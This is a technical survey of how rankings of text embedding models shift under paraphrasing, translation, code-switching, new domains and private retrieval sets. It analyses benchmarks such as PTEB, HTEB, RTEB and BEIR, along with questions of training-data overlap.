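The balance of task types strongly affects some models' results. BERTimbau-large, a Portuguese language model not tuned to produce embeddings, ranks third of 93 on Stekel's four classification tasks. Yet BERTimbau and similar untuned Portuguese models average only 0.26 in retrieval and reranking, where general multilingual encoders average 0.52. Three Portuguese encoders tuned for search also reach 0.52. So the low retrieval average of Portuguese-specific models as a group reflects how developers trained them more than their focus on Portuguese.

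FinMTEB also weights its average differently from the MTEB average beside it. It counts each of its seven task types equally, so summarization makes up a seventh of the score, whereas in the original English MTEB it is one of 56 datasets. Weighting FinMTEB by the number of datasets instead doesn't change the order of the five models in both finance papers, but the weights can still matter for a model that is very weak on one task type.

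Label errors are harder to separate out. If a share q of the labels in a two-label task is wrong at random, every gap between models is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so with 15% wrong labels a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.5. Stekel looked for suspect labels by finding items that strong models tend to get wrong and weak models right. On four tasks, these made up 11% to 30% of the items he could analyse. In a dataset of hateful comments, the worst cases were mostly ones on which annotators could reasonably disagree. This method selects labels for review but doesn't prove that they are wrong, since strong models may share a systematic error.

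A label can also be correct but mean something different in a new subject. On FinMTEB's semantic-similarity tasks, the word-count method scores 48.5 and beats every neural encoder, the best of which reaches 43.8. Tang and Yang attribute this to specialist terms and the standard phrases that fill annual reports. One of the two English datasets covers subtle changes of meaning in such reports. Two sentences that differ in a single clause may count as nearly identical in a general similarity test, but an analyst cares most about that clause. This is close to a Y|X shift, and being good at judging ordinary similarity may not help with it.

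## The same test items, reworded, lengthened or translated

A new subject or language changes the texts, labels and difficulty together, so it is hard to tell which change reorders the models. Rewriting an existing test changes much less. A language model rewords each text, and researchers keep the original labels and score the encoder again. If the rewriting preserves the meaning, any change in the score comes from the new wording. Because the task is the same, researchers can measure how much each model's score drops as well as compare the order of models.

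### Paraphrasing at test time

Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, paraphrased 20 MTEB datasets that cover 25 languages. They generated fresh paraphrases in each of six runs, so that developers could not tune a model to a fixed set of test items. The procedure had three steps:

1. Three open language models rated the similarity of sentence pairs that people had already rated. Gemma 3 27B agreed best with the people, with an average rank correlation of 0.83.
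2. The same three models paraphrased these sentences, and Gemma rated how close each paraphrase was to the original in meaning, from 0 to 5. Its own paraphrases averaged 4.26, slightly below the other two models' 4.44 and 4.39. Frank and Afli still chose Gemma as the paraphraser, because it worked fastest and changed the most words.
3. Gemma paraphrased the test texts, and the encoders embedded the results. In retrieval tasks it paraphrased only the queries, because the document collections were too large.

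The choice in step 2 affects the size of the drops. Frank and Afli compared all three paraphrasers on one dataset, STS-B, and four of the five encoders dropped most on Gemma's paraphrases. The drop in the ImageNet retest similarly depended on which images went into the new test.

### Same order, different drops

Nine of the datasets are English similarity tasks. People rated how similar the texts in each pair are, and the encoder's score is the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings, times 100. The table shows the averages over the nine datasets.

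| Encoder | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.90 | 79.87 | 5.03 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 84.43 | 79.34 | 5.09 |
| E5-Mistral | 81.45 | 78.75 | 2.70 |
| all-mpnet-base | 80.35 | 75.39 | 4.96 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 69.31 | 67.62 | 1.69 |

The five encoders keep the same order, so Spearman's rho between the two columns of scores is 1. But rho between the original score and the drop is 0.8, so the better encoders tended to lose more, and the weakest lost least. Qwen3 is still the best of the five, but its lead over E5-Mistral shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.1.

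Rankings change more on individual datasets than in the average, and the leader changes on five of the nine. On STS12, Qwen3 falls by 14.2 points, from first place to third, and E5-Mistral takes the lead. That change is larger than the noise from paraphrasing, but some of the others are not, such as the one on STS13, where E5-Mistral leads by 0.16 points.

EmbeddingGemma's small drop is somewhat suspect. The model ranked 13th of 93 in Stekel's Portuguese benchmark, but here it trails mpnet, a much older encoder, by 11 points on similarity and 16 on a retrieval task. Its scores also rise with paraphrasing on four of the six English tasks outside similarity. Something in the setup may have lowered its scores on the original texts. Among the other four encoders, rho between score and drop is 0.6.

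The relation between score and drop also reverses in other languages. Frank and Afli tested four multilingual encoders on six datasets that include non-English texts, and the encoders again kept their order. The strongest lost the least (0.9 points) and the weakest lost the most (1.6), so rho between score and drop is −0.8. With four or five models, neither correlation is close to significant.

### Eight ways to rewrite a text

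Paraphrasing is only one way in which users' texts may differ from a benchmark's. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, uses Gemma to rewrite texts in eight ways along three axes:

- On the wording axis, it paraphrases a text, translates it into another language and back, or switches it between a formal and an informal style.
- On the length axis, it expands a text, summarizes it, or expands it and then summarizes the result.
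- On the language axis, it translates all texts into one randomly chosen language, or translates each text into its own random language.

The benchmark has 32 datasets in 42 languages. The researchers tested 16 encoders, eleven on the 19 English datasets and nine on the 13 multilingual ones, with four tested on both. They repeated each test with three random seeds. They also computed the original scores themselves, so "rank" here means a model's rank in their runs, not on the public leaderboard. The two can differ a lot. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which ranked third on the multilingual board in Stekel's comparison, ranks last of the eleven here on unaltered English texts. This adds to the suspicion that the model is easy to run with the wrong settings.

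On average, rewriting lowered scores by 8.4 points on the English datasets and by 2.0 on the multilingual ones. The language axis accounts for most of the difference, since without it the drops are 4.6 and 2.7 points.

NV-Embed-v2, first in the English ranking, falls to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rises from second to first, entirely because of translation. NV-Embed still ranks first on the wording and length axes, but it loses 11.5 points on the language axis, compared with 5.2 for F2LLM. Someone with only English texts would have no reason to prefer F2LLM on this evidence.

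### Agreement on one dataset and on the average

For each dataset, HTEB reports Kendall's tau between the model rankings on the original and rewritten text, then averages them. The mean is 0.555 for English and 0.761 for the multilingual datasets, and HTEB concludes that rewriting reorders the models substantially. A leaderboard ranks models by a score that combines many datasets, so the table also gives the tau between the models' average scores before and after rewriting, calculated from the published scores.

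| Axis | English, mean over datasets | English, average scores | Multilingual, mean over datasets | Multilingual, average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.742 | 0.96 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Length | 0.619 | 0.89 | 0.637 | 0.89 |
| Language | 0.373 | 0.60 | 0.658 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.555 | 0.67 | 0.761 | 0.78 |

When only the wording changes, the models' ranking by average score stays almost the same. Of the 55 pairs of English models, only Stella and Jasper swap places, and they were originally 0.3 points apart. The ranking of the nine multilingual models doesn't change.

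Tau is lower on single datasets partly because models often get nearly the same score on a dataset. On a test of counterfactual statements in Amazon reviews, two of the eleven encoders tie for first place with 92.24, and three others tie with 89.85. Small differences decide how such models rank after rewriting, and these differences partly cancel out over 19 datasets. Random variation in the rewriting explains little of the disagreement, since two runs of the English wording changes with different seeds have an average tau of 0.945 across datasets.

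The two kinds of tau suit different users. Someone who wants the best all-round encoder for reworded English text can rely on the average ranking. The mean tau over datasets is relevant to someone who has tested several encoders on one dataset and expects differently worded texts of the same kind. That mean is 0.742, so about 87% of model pairs keep their order. Neither tau applies to someone who has only the leaderboard average and one task of their own, because the task differs as well as the wording.

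Most of the reordering on the English language axis comes from encoders that the paper classes as multilingual overtaking those it classes as English-only. This accounts for nine of the eleven pairs of models that change places. The other two pairs are between English-only encoders, so the five multilingual encoders keep their order among themselves. A user who expects several languages could therefore predict much of the change from a model's documentation, without a robustness test.

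### Which models lose most

Models with higher original scores tend to lose more on the English wording and length axes combined (tau between original score and drop is 0.75). The original score does not predict the drop once the language axis is included (tau = −0.16), because some weak English-only encoders lose about 30 points on translated texts. It does not predict the drop on the multilingual datasets either (tau = 0.11).

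Larger models also lose points when the test items are rewritten. HTEB compares 14 models of different sizes from three families (F2LLM-v2, Qwen3-Embedding and Harrier) on the English datasets. Larger models score higher on both original and rewritten texts, but the gap between the two scores stays around five points for most model sizes. Size helps most when the texts are translated. Frank and Afli's earlier test of three Qwen3 encoders on similarity tasks found similar drops: 4.2 points for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 5.5 for the 4-billion model and 5.0 for the 8-billion model.

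The HTEB paper concludes that leaderboards based on unaltered texts should not serve as proxies for robustness. This holds if robustness means a small drop in score when the texts are reworded. But the same results support using the original scores to predict which model will do best on the reworded texts, at least when scores are averaged over many datasets.

Multilingual encoders sometimes gain from translation. On the multilingual datasets, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base scores 3.2 points higher on the translations than on the original texts. The likely reason is that translation moves some items from languages with little training text, such as Zulu, Hausa and Amharic, into Spanish, French, German, Turkish or Arabic, which the encoder probably handles better. The small average drop on multilingual data therefore doesn't show that encoders are more robust outside English.

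The drop is also smaller outside English when the items are the same. On STS-B, the eleven encoders lose an average of 14.9 points with the English version and 10.2 with a German translation. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli suggest that encoders may be overfitted to MTEB's English datasets and rely on particular words instead of meaning. A check in the later paper gives this little support. The drop averages 8.4 points where MTEB lists a dataset as part of a model's training data and 8.8 where it lists the dataset as unseen. The check is weak because the two groups contain different models and datasets, and MTEB's records cover only known overlap.

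### Does the right answer stay the same?

Each of these drops is evidence of poor robustness only if the original label is still correct after rewriting. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, even a perfect encoder will lose points.

For *PTEB*, people rated how similar paraphrases were to the originals, covering 50 paraphrases in each of eight languages with two ratings per item. The average was 4.05 out of 5, ranging from 4.43 in Arabic to 3.34 in Hausa, where 13% of the items received a zero. Nobody rated the English paraphrases, although most of the datasets were in English. In *HTEB*, however, three people rated 100 English texts for each of eight kinds of rewriting on two criteria, giving 4,800 ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean was 4.09 for carrying out the rewriting faithfully and 4.42 for fluency.

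These ratings apply to single texts, but many labels apply to pairs of texts. In the paper's example, two sentences describe a man with a guitar, and one adds that he sings. Expansion turns one sentence into a paragraph about a performer who may be in a city square or a tavern, and the other into a paragraph about a man by a sunlit window who may be practising for a concert. Each expansion keeps the core meaning of its sentence, and raters gave this kind of rewriting the highest quality score, 4.36. Yet the two paragraphs are less alike than the two sentences were, so an encoder that scores them as less similar may be correct.

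The researchers therefore asked people to rate the similarity of 50 original STS-B pairs and their rewritten versions, from 0 to 5.

| Rewriting | Mean, original pairs | Mean, rewritten pairs | Average difference per pair | Pairs within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2.36 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Expansion, then summary | 2.81 | 2.75 | 0.41 | 96% |
| Translation (40 pairs) | 2.49 | 2.39 | 0.45 | 90% |

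The means barely move, but the changes in single pairs may be large enough to matter. Suppose that the original similarities have a standard deviation s, and that rewriting changes the true similarity of each pair by a random amount with standard deviation c. An encoder whose judgements correlate r with the new similarities then has a correlation with the old labels of about

r × s / √(s² + c²).

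If the changes follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 0.65 corresponds to a c of about 0.81. With an s of 1.5, the factor is 0.88, so an encoder that would score 85 with correct labels scores 75. In *PTEB*, the average drop on STS-B was only 4.5 points, which suggests that much of the 0.65 comes from inconsistency among the raters. Their ratings of the unaltered pairs also differed from the official labels by 0.79 on average. But a study of this size can't rule out that changes in the correct labels, rather than fragile encoders, cause most of the drop in paraphrased similarity tasks.

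As in a Y|X shift, changed labels would also make better models lose more points. Multiplying scores by 0.88, for example, lowers a score of 85 by 10.2 points and a score of 70 by 8.4. The drops in HTEB are roughly proportional in this way. On wording and length, ten of the eleven English encoders lose between 6.2% and 7.4% of their original score, while Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B loses 3.1%. Real fragility shared by all encoders could produce the same pattern, so the data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a large drop in a high-scoring model is not by itself evidence of overfitting.

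Changed labels matter less for the order of models, though they can still reverse the order of models with close scores. Plain expansion reorders models more than any other change of length (a mean tau of 0.486 on English datasets and 0.439 on multilingual ones), and nobody checked whether the labels of text pairs remain correct after it.

Translation can test an encoder on languages it was not meant for. In four cases, an encoder trained for English loses 25 to 31 points on the language axis, but no one following its documentation would use it on Turkish text. HTEB acknowledges this and recommends omitting the axis or reporting it separately for English-only use. When each text is translated into a separately chosen language, a task may also compare two texts in different languages. That tests a separate skill, and the researchers did not check whether the pair labels remain correct.

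The rewriter also affects the results. Text written by a language model has its own patterns, and encoders trained on such text may have learned them. This could explain why E5-Mistral, whose training data were partly synthetic, lost only 2.7 points on similarity tasks in Frank and Afli's first study, while mpnet, mxbai and Qwen3 lost about 5. In HTEB, however, its drop on the wording axis is 4.0, close to the average of 4.1. Nobody has yet systematically compared encoders trained with and without machine-written text.

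When a second model, Qwen3-8B, rewrote the English datasets, the scores of three encoders fell by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 7.9 for Gemma. Qwen's summaries lowered their scores by only 1.3 points, compared with 6.4 for Gemma's, probably because Qwen's kept 63% of the words on average and Gemma's kept 37%. Three encoders are too few to show much about rank. The researchers also kept each encoder's instruction fixed, although Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that the instruction's wording can change the ranking too.

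Even with perfect labels, rewritten items would reproduce only some of the changes that occur in practice. HTEB states that its scores give no general guarantee about real-world distribution shift. For example, people who write to a bank next year will use new words, but they will also ask about new products and problems that don't appear in a paraphrase of last year's message.

### Damaged texts and mixed languages

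In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) altered documents by fixed rules to test the robustness of five commercial encoders. They also tested other skills, including clustering on 11 MTEB datasets. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored highest on clustering (0.483) and lowest on robustness (0.011). Across the five encoders, the correlation between the two scores (rho) is −0.6, which is far from statistically significant.

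The robustness score is hard to interpret. To score well, an encoder must place lightly damaged copies of a document (with random capitals, missing letters or digits in place of letters) closest to the original, then a summary, then copies with their sentences or words in random order. But a document with its sentences shuffled still contains every sentence of the original, and a search engine might reasonably place it above a summary. The paper also defines the score in two ways. In the main text it is a count of documents for which the whole order is correct, while in the appendix it is an average of three separate comparisons.

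Another test in the same study gave the opposite result. Goel and colleagues added 18 altered versions of each document to retrieval collections and measured how much of its original nDCG@10 each encoder kept. The encoder text-embedding-3-small came second of five, and rho between the share kept and the clustering score was 0.6. So for the same five encoders, the relation between benchmark score and robustness can be negative or positive, depending on the alterations and the measure.

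Bilingual people often mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, built CS-MTEB by having a language model mix a second language into 11 MTEB-style tasks. On the original English texts, e5-large-v2 leads Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 55.9 to 54.6. With some Chinese mixed in, it trails 40.7 to 45.3, and it also trails with Japanese, German and Spanish. The cause is probably the same as on HTEB's language axis, since e5-large-v2 is centred on English and the Arctic model is multilingual.

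The same paper includes a smaller test without machine rewriting. Three of the researchers, native Chinese speakers who work in English, rewrote the queries of four retrieval datasets in a mixture of English and Chinese, but not the documents. Nine encoders mostly kept their order, with a tau of 0.83 between average scores on the original and mixed-language queries. The better encoders tended to lose less, the opposite of what happened with reworded English, but the relation was weak (tau between score and drop was −0.39). The drops differed more clearly by training language. The two English-centred encoders, e5-large-v2 and all-MiniLM-L12-v2, lost about 12 points each, while the seven multilingual ones lost between 2.4 and 7.0.

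## Private retrieval collections and overlap with training data

Developers have known the subjects and documents of public tests for years, so their encoders may fit these too closely, even if a test is reworded. Checking for this requires collections that the developers have not used. In October 2025, MTEB's maintainers launched a retrieval benchmark that keeps some of its datasets private. In published scores for 18 models, the same group leads on both the open and the private datasets, but the order within that group on the open datasets predicts little about the order on the private ones.

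### How developers can fit a benchmark without seeing its test items

Direct contamination occurs when test items enter the training data, often unintentionally. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a lightweight retrieval benchmark, notes that developers pretrain recent encoders on so much of the public web that the training data may include a benchmark's test queries and documents. The model may then recall a test item from training instead of judging it.

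Scores can also rise without test items leaking into the training data. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination of single test items from "biased overtraining" on the whole task.

The most common overlap between an encoder's training data and a benchmark comes from training on a dataset's training split. An encoder trained on Banking77's training questions has not seen the test questions, but it has learned the bank's intents and how its customers write. The test is therefore in-distribution for that encoder and harder for one that never trained on Banking77. This practice is legitimate, and a bank with similar customers may want such an encoder, but the score predicts less about how the encoder will do on other data.

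Developers can also write training data that resembles the benchmark. Octen, a company whose models compete on the maintainers' new board, says it made millions of query-document pairs for the board's four specialist fields (law, finance, healthcare and code) in all 20 of the board's languages. For law, it took key clauses from legal documents and generated queries such as requests for relevant case law. This may produce a better encoder for lawyers, but it can also raise the model's rank by more than its performance in other fields would justify.

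The third route needs no special training data. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and each version's benchmark score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring version will on average score 1.9 points above its true level, and it will lose that excess on a new test. If the versions also differ in true quality, with the same standard deviation, the winner will on average score about 2.6 points above the average version, and only half of that lead is real. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, the developer stephantul points out that anyone with enough computing power can raise a model's MTEB rank this way without training on any MTEB data, and then disclose only the changes that worked.

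### MTEB's zero-shot score

MTEB's maintainers try to make the first of these routes visible. As Chung and colleagues define it, a model's zero-shot score on a benchmark is

z = 1 − (number of the benchmark's datasets that the model trained on) / (number of datasets in the benchmark).

E5-Mistral scores 95% on the second version of the English board, where the score is the share of datasets a model has not trained on. A model that had trained on two datasets from a board of 40 would get the same score. Chung and colleagues take E5-Mistral's strong results on the datasets it did not train on as a sign that it generalizes well to unseen tasks.

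At first, the maintainers used the score as a filter. The leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% and models whose training data were unknown, so it hid any model whose developer declared even one benchmark dataset. Users objected that this penalized transparency, and the maintainers switched to a more gradual approach that shows the overlap as context for a model's results.

The score still depends on what developers declare. *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings that uses MTEB's records, found that developers had declared overlap with at least one task for 15 of its 33 models and no overlap for 11, and had not listed training datasets for the other 7. Those seven would have scored 100% by default, so the researchers marked their scores as not available.

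Even with full disclosure, the formula counts datasets without measuring how much a model learned from each. A model trained on two small classification sets gets the same score as one trained on two large search collections, although the second may have gained an advantage on many retrieval tasks. The formula also leaves out synthetic imitations of a dataset, near-duplicates under another name, and repeated selection by benchmark score. A low zero-shot score is also weak evidence of fragility. In HTEB, encoders lost about as many points to rewriting on datasets declared as training data as on datasets listed as unseen.

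### RTEB's open and private datasets

Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB), with 20 open and 13 private datasets. Most come from law, healthcare, finance and code. The main score is nDCG@10. Anyone can download the open datasets and repeat the tests. For each private dataset, the maintainers publish a description, statistics and sample items, and run the models themselves. They promise to test on the private data only through public channels and not to publish models trained on it.

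Much of the text in the private datasets is public, so models may have seen it in training. One dataset contains Japanese laws from a government website, and another contains tax cases from the open archive of France's Conseil d'État. A finance dataset reuses TAT-QA, a published set of questions about tables and text. Another draws partly on FiQA, a collection of financial questions that MTEB also uses. An encoder trained on FiQA may therefore have trained on part of a private dataset, even if its developers followed the rules. Testing a commercial model that runs only on its vendor's servers also means sending the vendor the private queries and documents, though not the labels that link them.

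Outsiders can't easily check the private results. *HAKARI-Bench* presents a smaller version of RTEB, which could include only 14 of the open English tasks, and warns that this version can't show how contaminated a model is.

### What a fall from open to private data can show

According to Hugging Face, a model that scores much lower on the private datasets than on the open ones has probably overfitted. But the private datasets may simply be harder. A simple account of the two scores separates these explanations:

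open score = skill − difficulty of the open data + inflation

private score = skill − difficulty of the private data

Here inflation is the number of points that a model gained by fitting the open data in particular. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

fall = (difficulty of the private data − difficulty of the open data) + inflation.

A model's fall in score from the public to the private collection combines the difference in difficulty with any inflation of its public score, so one model's fall doesn't reveal its inflation. The difference in difficulty is the same for every model, so it cancels out when two models are compared. If one falls by 8 points and another by 3, the first model's inflation is 5 points larger. Any inflation that all models share also cancels out, so comparing falls would not reveal inflation from an open dataset that every developer had trained on.

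The account also assumes that a change in difficulty affects all models equally, which is doubtful here. Seven of the 13 private datasets are at least partly in German, French or Japanese, but only four of the 20 open ones include languages other than English. An English-focused encoder can therefore fall behind other models on the private data without having overfitted. Soon after the launch, a reader commented that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets. A co-author of the announcement replied that the default board is multilingual and that RTEB also has an English version.

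### Eighteen models with both scores

Octen published average scores for 21 models as part of its claim to first place on RTEB as of 12 January 2026, and 18 of the models have both an open and a private average. The overall means in the table are consistent with averaging over 16 open and 13 private datasets, so the open average probably leaves out some of the datasets announced at the launch.

Every one of the 18 models scores higher on the private datasets. The fitted line is

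private score = 39.7 + 0.54 × open score,

and the last column of the table shows how far each model lies above or below it. This is the same idea as effective robustness, with the open score in place of the ordinary one. The ranks, gains and distances are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Open score (rank) | Private score (rank) | Gain | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
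| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 (1) | 81.6 (2) | 2.0 | −1.3 |
| Octen-Embedding-4B | 77.5 (2) | 79.4 (6) | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| MoD-Embedding | 76.4 (3) | 79.0 (7) | 2.6 | −2.2 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.3 (4) | 82.8 (1) | 8.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.1 (5) | 78.4 (8) | 5.3 | −1.0 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.2 (6) | 80.8 (4) | 8.6 | +1.8 |
| voyage-3.5 | 71.4 (7) | 81.0 (3) | 9.6 | +2.5 |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | 66.5 (8) | 76.6 (9) | 10.1 | +0.8 |
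| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 65.3 (9) | 79.4 (5) | 14.1 | +4.2 |
| GritLM-7B | 61.9 (10) | 73.9 (10) | 12.0 | +0.5 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 61.1 (11) | 71.3 (11) | 10.2 | −1.6 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.1 (12) | 66.9 (17) | 8.9 | −4.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 54.8 (13) | 68.6 (14) | 13.8 | −0.9 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 54.0 (14) | 70.8 (13) | 16.8 | +1.8 |
| gte-multilingual-base | 52.9 (15) | 67.0 (16) | 14.1 | −1.5 |
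| text-embedding-3-small | 52.6 (16) | 66.3 (18) | 13.7 | −2.0 |
| bge-m3 | 52.2 (17) | 67.3 (15) | 15.1 | −0.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 50.9 (18) | 70.9 (12) | 20.0 | +3.6 |

The two rankings agree fairly well. Spearman's rho is 0.83 (approximate 95% interval 0.6 to 0.94). Kendall's tau is 0.65, which means 82% of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

Nearly all of this agreement comes from large differences between models. The same nine models lead on both kinds of data, and GritLM-7B and text-embedding-3-large come tenth and eleventh on both. All 27 pairs of models that change order are within the top nine or the bottom seven. Rho is 0.27 among the top nine and −0.29 among the bottom seven, and neither is distinguishable from zero. A developer who chose Octen-Embedding-8B, the leader on the open datasets, would still have lost only 1.2 points on the private datasets compared with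 the best model there.

The higher a model's score on the open datasets, the less it gained on the private ones (rho = −0.90). Fitting to the open datasets could cause this, but so could the private datasets being easier, with less difference between the scores of good and mediocre models. The standard deviation across models is 10.0 points on the open datasets and 5.9 on the private ones. As with the finance benchmark, this narrower spread alone would make the top models look worst.

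Octen presents the similarity of its scores on the open and private datasets as proof that its models don't overfit. But the other models gained an average of 11 points on the private datasets, so Octen's gain of 2 suggests, if anything, overfitting to the open ones. A comparison with Qwen3-Embedding-8B is more informative, since Octen built its models by training the Qwen3 series further. Octen-Embedding-8B scores 6.4 points higher than the Qwen3 model on the open datasets and 3.2 points higher on the private ones. About half of the improvement carried over, roughly what the line predicts for any two models that far apart. Octen's synthetic data thus seem to have produced a real improvement in these fields. But the open and private datasets cover the same subjects, so the synthetic data could have raised both scores, and the private scores don't show how the model would do in other fields.

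NV-Embed-v2 falls furthest below the line. It had the best scores on HTEB's unaltered English texts, yet it ranks 17th of 18 on the private datasets. Overfitting is one possible reason. The model may also be weaker in languages other than English, since it lost more than most of its strong rivals when HTEB translated the texts. But E5-Mistral, whose base model Stekel describes as English-only, gained more on the private datasets than any other model, which complicates the language explanation. Scores for each dataset would help separate the two explanations, because the models could then be compared on the English datasets alone.

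These results are better evidence about RTEB than about MTEB's general ranking. Both averages come from retrieval datasets that the same people chose from the same few fields, so they probably agree more closely than a general MTEB rank would with performance on a company's own documents. Octen also chose which models to list.

### The removal of the private column

MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* leaderboard no longer shows scores on private datasets. The maintainers write on its page that they have "temporarily removed the 'Private' column." According to the page, the benchmark has 30 tasks in 22 languages and still contains both open and private datasets. Developers can request results on the private tasks, but readers can't use the leaderboard to compare models on them.

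The most likely reason is a dispute over who could see the data. Octen says it complained on the project's GitHub page that some participants had access to the private datasets while their competitors did not. Those participants could tune their models to the datasets, perhaps unintentionally. According to Octen, core members of the MTEB team acknowledged the structural advantage, and people began to discuss temporarily removing the private results and setting up a multi-party oversight committee. Octen had an interest in the outcome because its models rank higher on the open datasets than on the private ones.

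At least one link between the benchmark and a competitor is public. The launch announcement has an author whose Hugging Face profile lists Voyage AI, which makes two of the models in the table. This affiliation doesn't show that anyone at Voyage AI used the private data to improve a model.

Octen also argues that some models have their main advantage on the private datasets, and the scores fit that description. The larger Voyage model is 5.2 points behind Octen-Embedding-8B on the open data and 1.2 points ahead on the private data. An advantage for Voyage on the private datasets could explain this reversal, but so could Octen's training having fitted the open ones. Both Voyage models are between 2 and 3 points above the fitted line. Cohere's model and E5-Mistral are further above it, and E5-Mistral was released well over a year before RTEB, so a model can score this far above the line without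 privileged access to the benchmark.

### Other tests on unseen collections

A test collection released after the models were trained reduces the risk of contamination without having to be kept secret. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) uses SkillRet, a retrieval test with 4,997 queries and 6,660 candidate skills for AI agents, which was released after the training cutoffs of all five encoders in the study. The paper uses it to test a way to repair encoders damaged by specialist fine-tuning, but newer collections could also be used to check leaderboard ranks. Some risk of contamination remains, since a new benchmark may contain older text from the web.

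RTEB's private datasets also allowed a small comparison of two common ways to train static embedding models. These models store a fixed list of numbers for each word or piece of a word and average the lists over the text, so they are very fast but ignore context. In knowledge distillation, the static model learns to imitate a larger model's embeddings. In supervised training, it learns from large sets of example texts, such as pairs that belong together. stephantul expected the distilled models to do better on unseen data, reasoning that they copy a general ability while supervised models learn to solve particular problems. Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of MTEB's maintainers, ran two models of each kind on RTEB.

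| Model | Training | MTEB average | RTEB open | RTEB private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| potion-base-8m (English) | Distilled | 53.3 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| static-retrieval-mrl-en-v1 (English) | Supervised | 51.3 | 29.1 | 44.5 |
| potion-multilingual-128m | Distilled | 47.2 | 23.2 | 36.6 |
| static-similarity-mrl-multilingual-v1 | Supervised | 47.2 | 24.5 | 43.7 |

In both comparisons, the supervised model scored about 7 points higher on the private datasets. In the English pair, the distilled model has the higher MTEB average, so choosing by that average would have meant choosing the weaker model on the private datasets. This is at least partly because the average includes tasks other than retrieval; the supervised model already scored higher on MTEB's retrieval tasks. In the multilingual pair, the MTEB averages were nearly equal and the open RTEB scores differed by only 1.3 points, so neither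 suggested a gap as large as the one on the private datasets. The supervised multilingual model was trained only on similarity data, so retrieval training can't explain its lead.

In both pairs, the model with the higher open RTEB score also did better on the private datasets, and by a wider margin. Two pairs of unusually simple models are too few to show how often that happens, and the private datasets also differ from the open ones in language and subject.

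## Retrieval when the kind of query changes

Developers can't see the documents in a private collection such as RTEB's, but the queries may still be of a familiar kind. In most search tests, a relevant document answers a short question. A debater may instead want the best argument against a claim, and a student may want a solved problem that uses the same theorem as her own. These queries change what counts as relevant, so they can change how models rank even if the subject and language stay the same.

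### Trained on one collection, tested on eighteen

MS MARCO is a collection of short search-engine questions, most with a single passage marked as relevant. Developers trained, and often tested, many early neural retrievers on it. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 other English datasets, covering nine tasks from fact checking to argument retrieval. The baseline was BM25, a keyword method that needs no training. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

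The table gives nDCG@10, times 100. The means and ranks are calculated from the published scores.

| System | Method | MS MARCO (rank) | Mean of the 18 others (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25+CE | BM25, then a model that reads query and document together | 41.3 (1) | 47.6 (1) |
| TAS-B | Embedding | 40.8 (2–3) | 41.5 (5) |
| GenQ | Embedding, adapted to each dataset with synthetic queries | 40.8 (2–3) | 41.0 (6) |
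| ColBERT | Many embeddings per text | 40.1 (4) | 43.1 (3) |
| ANCE | Embedding | 38.8 (5) | 38.9 (7) |
| SPARTA | Learned word weights | 35.1 (6) | 33.9 (8) |
| docT5query | BM25 on documents expanded with machine-written queries | 33.8 (7) | 43.4 (2) |
| DeepCT | BM25 with learned word weights | 29.6 (8) | 30.7 (9) |
| BM25 | Keywords | 22.8 (9) | 42.3 (4) |
| DPR | Embedding, not trained on MS MARCO | 17.7 (10) | 23.7 (10) |

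Thakur and colleagues conclude that performance on the training domain is not a good indicator of performance elsewhere. Their main example is BM25, which trails the systems trained on MS MARCO by 7 to 18 points on that dataset but beats six of the nine other systems on the remaining datasets.

Spearman's rho between the two columns is 0.52 (the paper's own averages, which differ slightly, give 0.56). Most of the disagreement comes from BM25 and docT5query. Without them rho is 0.92, though leaving out systems after seeing their scores inflates the correlation. The four embedding models keep their order, apart from a tie on MS MARCO. The warning therefore applies mainly to comparisons between keyword search and trained systems, which matter less on a leaderboard of embedding models.

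Some of BM25's success also came from incomplete labels. Annotators can't read every document, so they judge a pool of candidates that existing systems have found, and everything outside the pool counts as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers on the pandemic, annotators had never judged 14% of ANCE's top ten results and 32% of TAS-B's, compared with 6% of BM25's. When Thakur and colleagues judged the missing documents, without knowing which system had found them, ANCE's score rose from 65.4 to 73.5 and BM25's only from 65.6 to 66.8. Across the nine systems they checked, the rank correlation with MS MARCO rose from 0.50 to 0.64, so incomplete labels can make a ranking look less stable than it is.

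### How a test of transfer became familiar

BEIR later supplied the retrieval tasks for MTEB's original English benchmark. Seven of BEIR's 18 datasets come with training data, ranging from 920 to 170,000 examples, and developers of later encoders added such data to their training mixtures. The 2021 results already show that training on a dataset can raise a model's rank on it. DPR came last overall but third of ten on Natural Questions, which it had trained on. There it beat TAS-B, which scored 18 points higher than DPR on average across the benchmark. Natural Questions was also the only dataset on which DPR beat BM25.

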